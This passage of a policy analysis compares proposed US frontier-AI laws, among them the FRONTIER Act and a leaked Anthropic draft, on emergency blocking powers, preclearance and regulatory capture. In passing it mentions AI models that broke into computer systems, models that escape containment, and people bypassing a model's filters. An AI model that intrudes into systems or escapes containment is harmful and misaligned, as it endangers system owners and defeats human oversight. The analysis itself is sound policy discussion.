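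In return for these federal powers, states would lose some of their own. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill is meant to override. States could still protect children and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy. Bullock opposed the June draft because it would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated AI development. But Bullock considered a direct swap of state safety rules for federal ones very reasonable, and the July version is much closer to that.

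The under secretary may raise the law's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. A lab that learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power could therefore escape the law entirely, and this weakness will grow with time.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, dates its last edit to 29 September. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires independent evaluators and overrides some state laws, but it makes blocking a model much harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, says the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The court would be in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's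 draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with the department but need no licence |
| What triggers a block | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale |
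| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge |
| Who must prove what | The department must show adequate evidence if the lab asks for a hearing | The department must convince the judge before it can block anything |
| How long a block lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before the block begins |

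Under the draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. A judge would probably consider that anyway, but if the law mentions only the harms of a block, lawyers could argue that Congress meant those harms to count for more.

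Anthropic had proposed a stronger power on 10 June, two days before the government forced it to withdraw its models. Its framework would let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The power would apply when there was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported, and the harm would not have to be imminent.

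Hashim attributes the weaker draft to a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". This seems right, since the court petition and the lack of deference would protect a lab from the treatment Anthropic received in June, though they would also protect a reckless lab.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about slowing AI development were too new. Mowshowitz replied that circulating such a weak bill showed that Anthropic could accept a bad compromise.

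Hashim says the draft has good provisions on labs' security and on models that escape containment. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because it would also override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. That is a problem if politics moves much more slowly than AI, as Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

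### Two other plans

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei asks for more than the leaked draft does. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

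This plan moves the government's role to an earlier stage. A lab can use a new model for months before selling it, and a law that covers only releases doesn't address accidents during that time. The FRONTIER Act also addresses this gap, since its emergency orders can cover development and internal use. Unlike an emergency order, Amodei's waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. That would make it more predictable, but it would also delay models that turned out to be harmless.

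The Federation of American Scientists would keep the voluntary review under the June executive order and improve it. It wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the work an organisation does, and proposes government-funded research centres as outside assessors. The outside assessments would be modelled on FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

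These changes would be the quickest of the proposals to adopt because they would not require an act of Congress. They would make favouritism easier to spot, because an organisation that met the criteria but was turned away could point to the text. But they would not give labs any new protection from export controls, or give the government a new way to stop a lab that declined the review.

More proposals followed the summer's accidents. In September, Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) listed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that its sponsors proposed after AI models broke into computer systems.

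### Would the withdrawal of Fable 5 have been lawful?

In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The letter would probably have been unlawful under the FRONTIER Act, which would allow officials, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. Under the Act, Anthropic could have sued at once to have a court declare the letter unenforceable.

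The government's one good reply would have been that Lutnick was controlling an export, not responding to a catastrophe. The ban on other methods applies only when officials act wholly or largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and his letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might get the models. A court might not have believed him, because officials had spoken of a national security threat from hacking.

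Lutnick could also have used section 8, but he would have had to make a preliminary determination that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and there is little public evidence that it did. Under the bill, help with a "cyber weapon", which it does not define, counts toward such a risk only if the help "is not publicly available". Anthropic found that all eight models it tested could produce the exploit code in the Amazon report. The department could have answered that it was worried about what else Fable 5 could do once someone bypassed its filters.

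The order would have had to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, which Lutnick's letter did not do. It would also have needed a reason that applied to Mythos 5. Anthropic would have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless Lutnick explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. A demand to shut down within 90 minutes that did not explain the threat would hardly have met that requirement.

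But Anthropic would have had little chance to challenge a weak order in time:

| Date | What the FRONTIER Act would have allowed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | A provisional order takes both models offline, and Anthropic asks for a hearing and for the order to be lifted |
| 26 June | Last day for the secretary to answer the request to lift the order |
| 30 June | The controls end, as they did in fact |
| 12 July | Last day for the department to decide after the hearing |
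| 19 July | Last day the provisional order could run, a week after the latest date for that decision |

The 18-day shutdown could have begun and ended without a decision from a hearing or a review by a judge. Anthropic would have known what it was accused of and how to get its models back, but it would have had to rely on the department to correct its own mistake.

Anthropic's own draft would have made the withdrawal plainly unlawful, because Lutnick had no court order. Both models would have stayed online while he sought one. He would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and the judge would also have weighed the harm to defenders who relied on the models. On the public evidence, he would probably have lost. If the government had stronger secret evidence, it could presumably have shown it to the judge privately. Federal judges can rule on urgent requests within a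 day, but that is a long time if attackers are already using the model.

The two texts also cover different models. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the limits on export controls would have applied to Fable 5 if Anthropic had trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold in Anthropic's draft is 10^25.

### Should every model need approval?

None of these proposals would require a lab to get approval before each release, although some officials had talked in the spring of an "FDA for AI". The argument for preclearance begins with the June action against Fable 5, which Bullock calls a "de facto licensing regime". He criticises the government for improvising with powers nobody had designed for AI. If officials are going to decide which models may go on sale, a law can at least make them do it openly.

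A good licensing law would make officials publish their criteria and give reasons for a refusal. Two labs with similar models would face the same tests, and a lab that failed could appeal. Officials would also make their decision before customers depended on the model. For open-weight models, requiring approval before release might be the only control that works, because no one can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

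The most immediate objection to preclearance is that it delays releases. Suppose labs finish 20 frontier models in a year, and tests show that 15 are clearly acceptable and one is clearly dangerous, while the results for the other four are unclear. A sensible government would allow the 15 and stop the dangerous one under either preclearance or emergency orders, though preclearance would make the 15 wait for their results. Preclearance would also hold back the four unclear models because the labs could not prove them safe, whereas under emergency orders they would go on sale unless the government could prove them dangerous. Whether preclearance is worth the delay depends mostly on how bad the worst of those four could be.

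Preclearance may also favour large firms. If an application cost $20 million in tests and staff, a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on the application, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Congress could exempt small companies, but a small company can build a dangerous model, and the exemption would end just as a company started to compete with the leaders.

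The most serious objection to preclearance is political, because an official who dislikes a company could hold up its model simply by being slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would have to issue an order to stop the model and defend that order. Every later administration would also inherit a licensing agency, including administrations that the agency's creators would not have trusted. The courts offer only partial protection. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain label against Anthropic.

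Requiring approval before release lets an official block a model by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act already provides for written reasons and an appeal. It would offer most of the benefits that supporters want from preclearance without an approval requirement if it also gave officials a fixed period to test a model before release, as merger law does for reviewing mergers, and let a judge review a provisional order within days.

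### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is that a leading lab wants rules that it can afford to follow but its competitors can't.

Amodei's supporters can reply that the rules would apply only to large companies. Anthropic (2026) limited its June framework to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Most start-ups are well below these thresholds. But this does not fully answer Sacks, because the competitors that most threaten a leading lab are the ones about to exceed these thresholds.

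Three of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, also backed his call for a slowdown in September, so it is hard to argue that the idea benefits only Anthropic. The established labs could still benefit as a group.

The November plan's content is a better defence. Waiting before using a stronger model hurts the leading lab most, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. Evaluators inside the labs and a government that can block training would burden Anthropic too, and it has already had two models taken off the market.

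Sacks's charge fits parts of the October draft better than it fits the November plan. The draft would let labs pay unlicensed evaluators and set a high bar for blocking a model, which would make things easier for large labs. It would also override state laws that might otherwise hold them to stricter rules. Safety advocates attacked the draft for these reasons, while Sacks objected to government control that he thought would protect the leading labs from competition.
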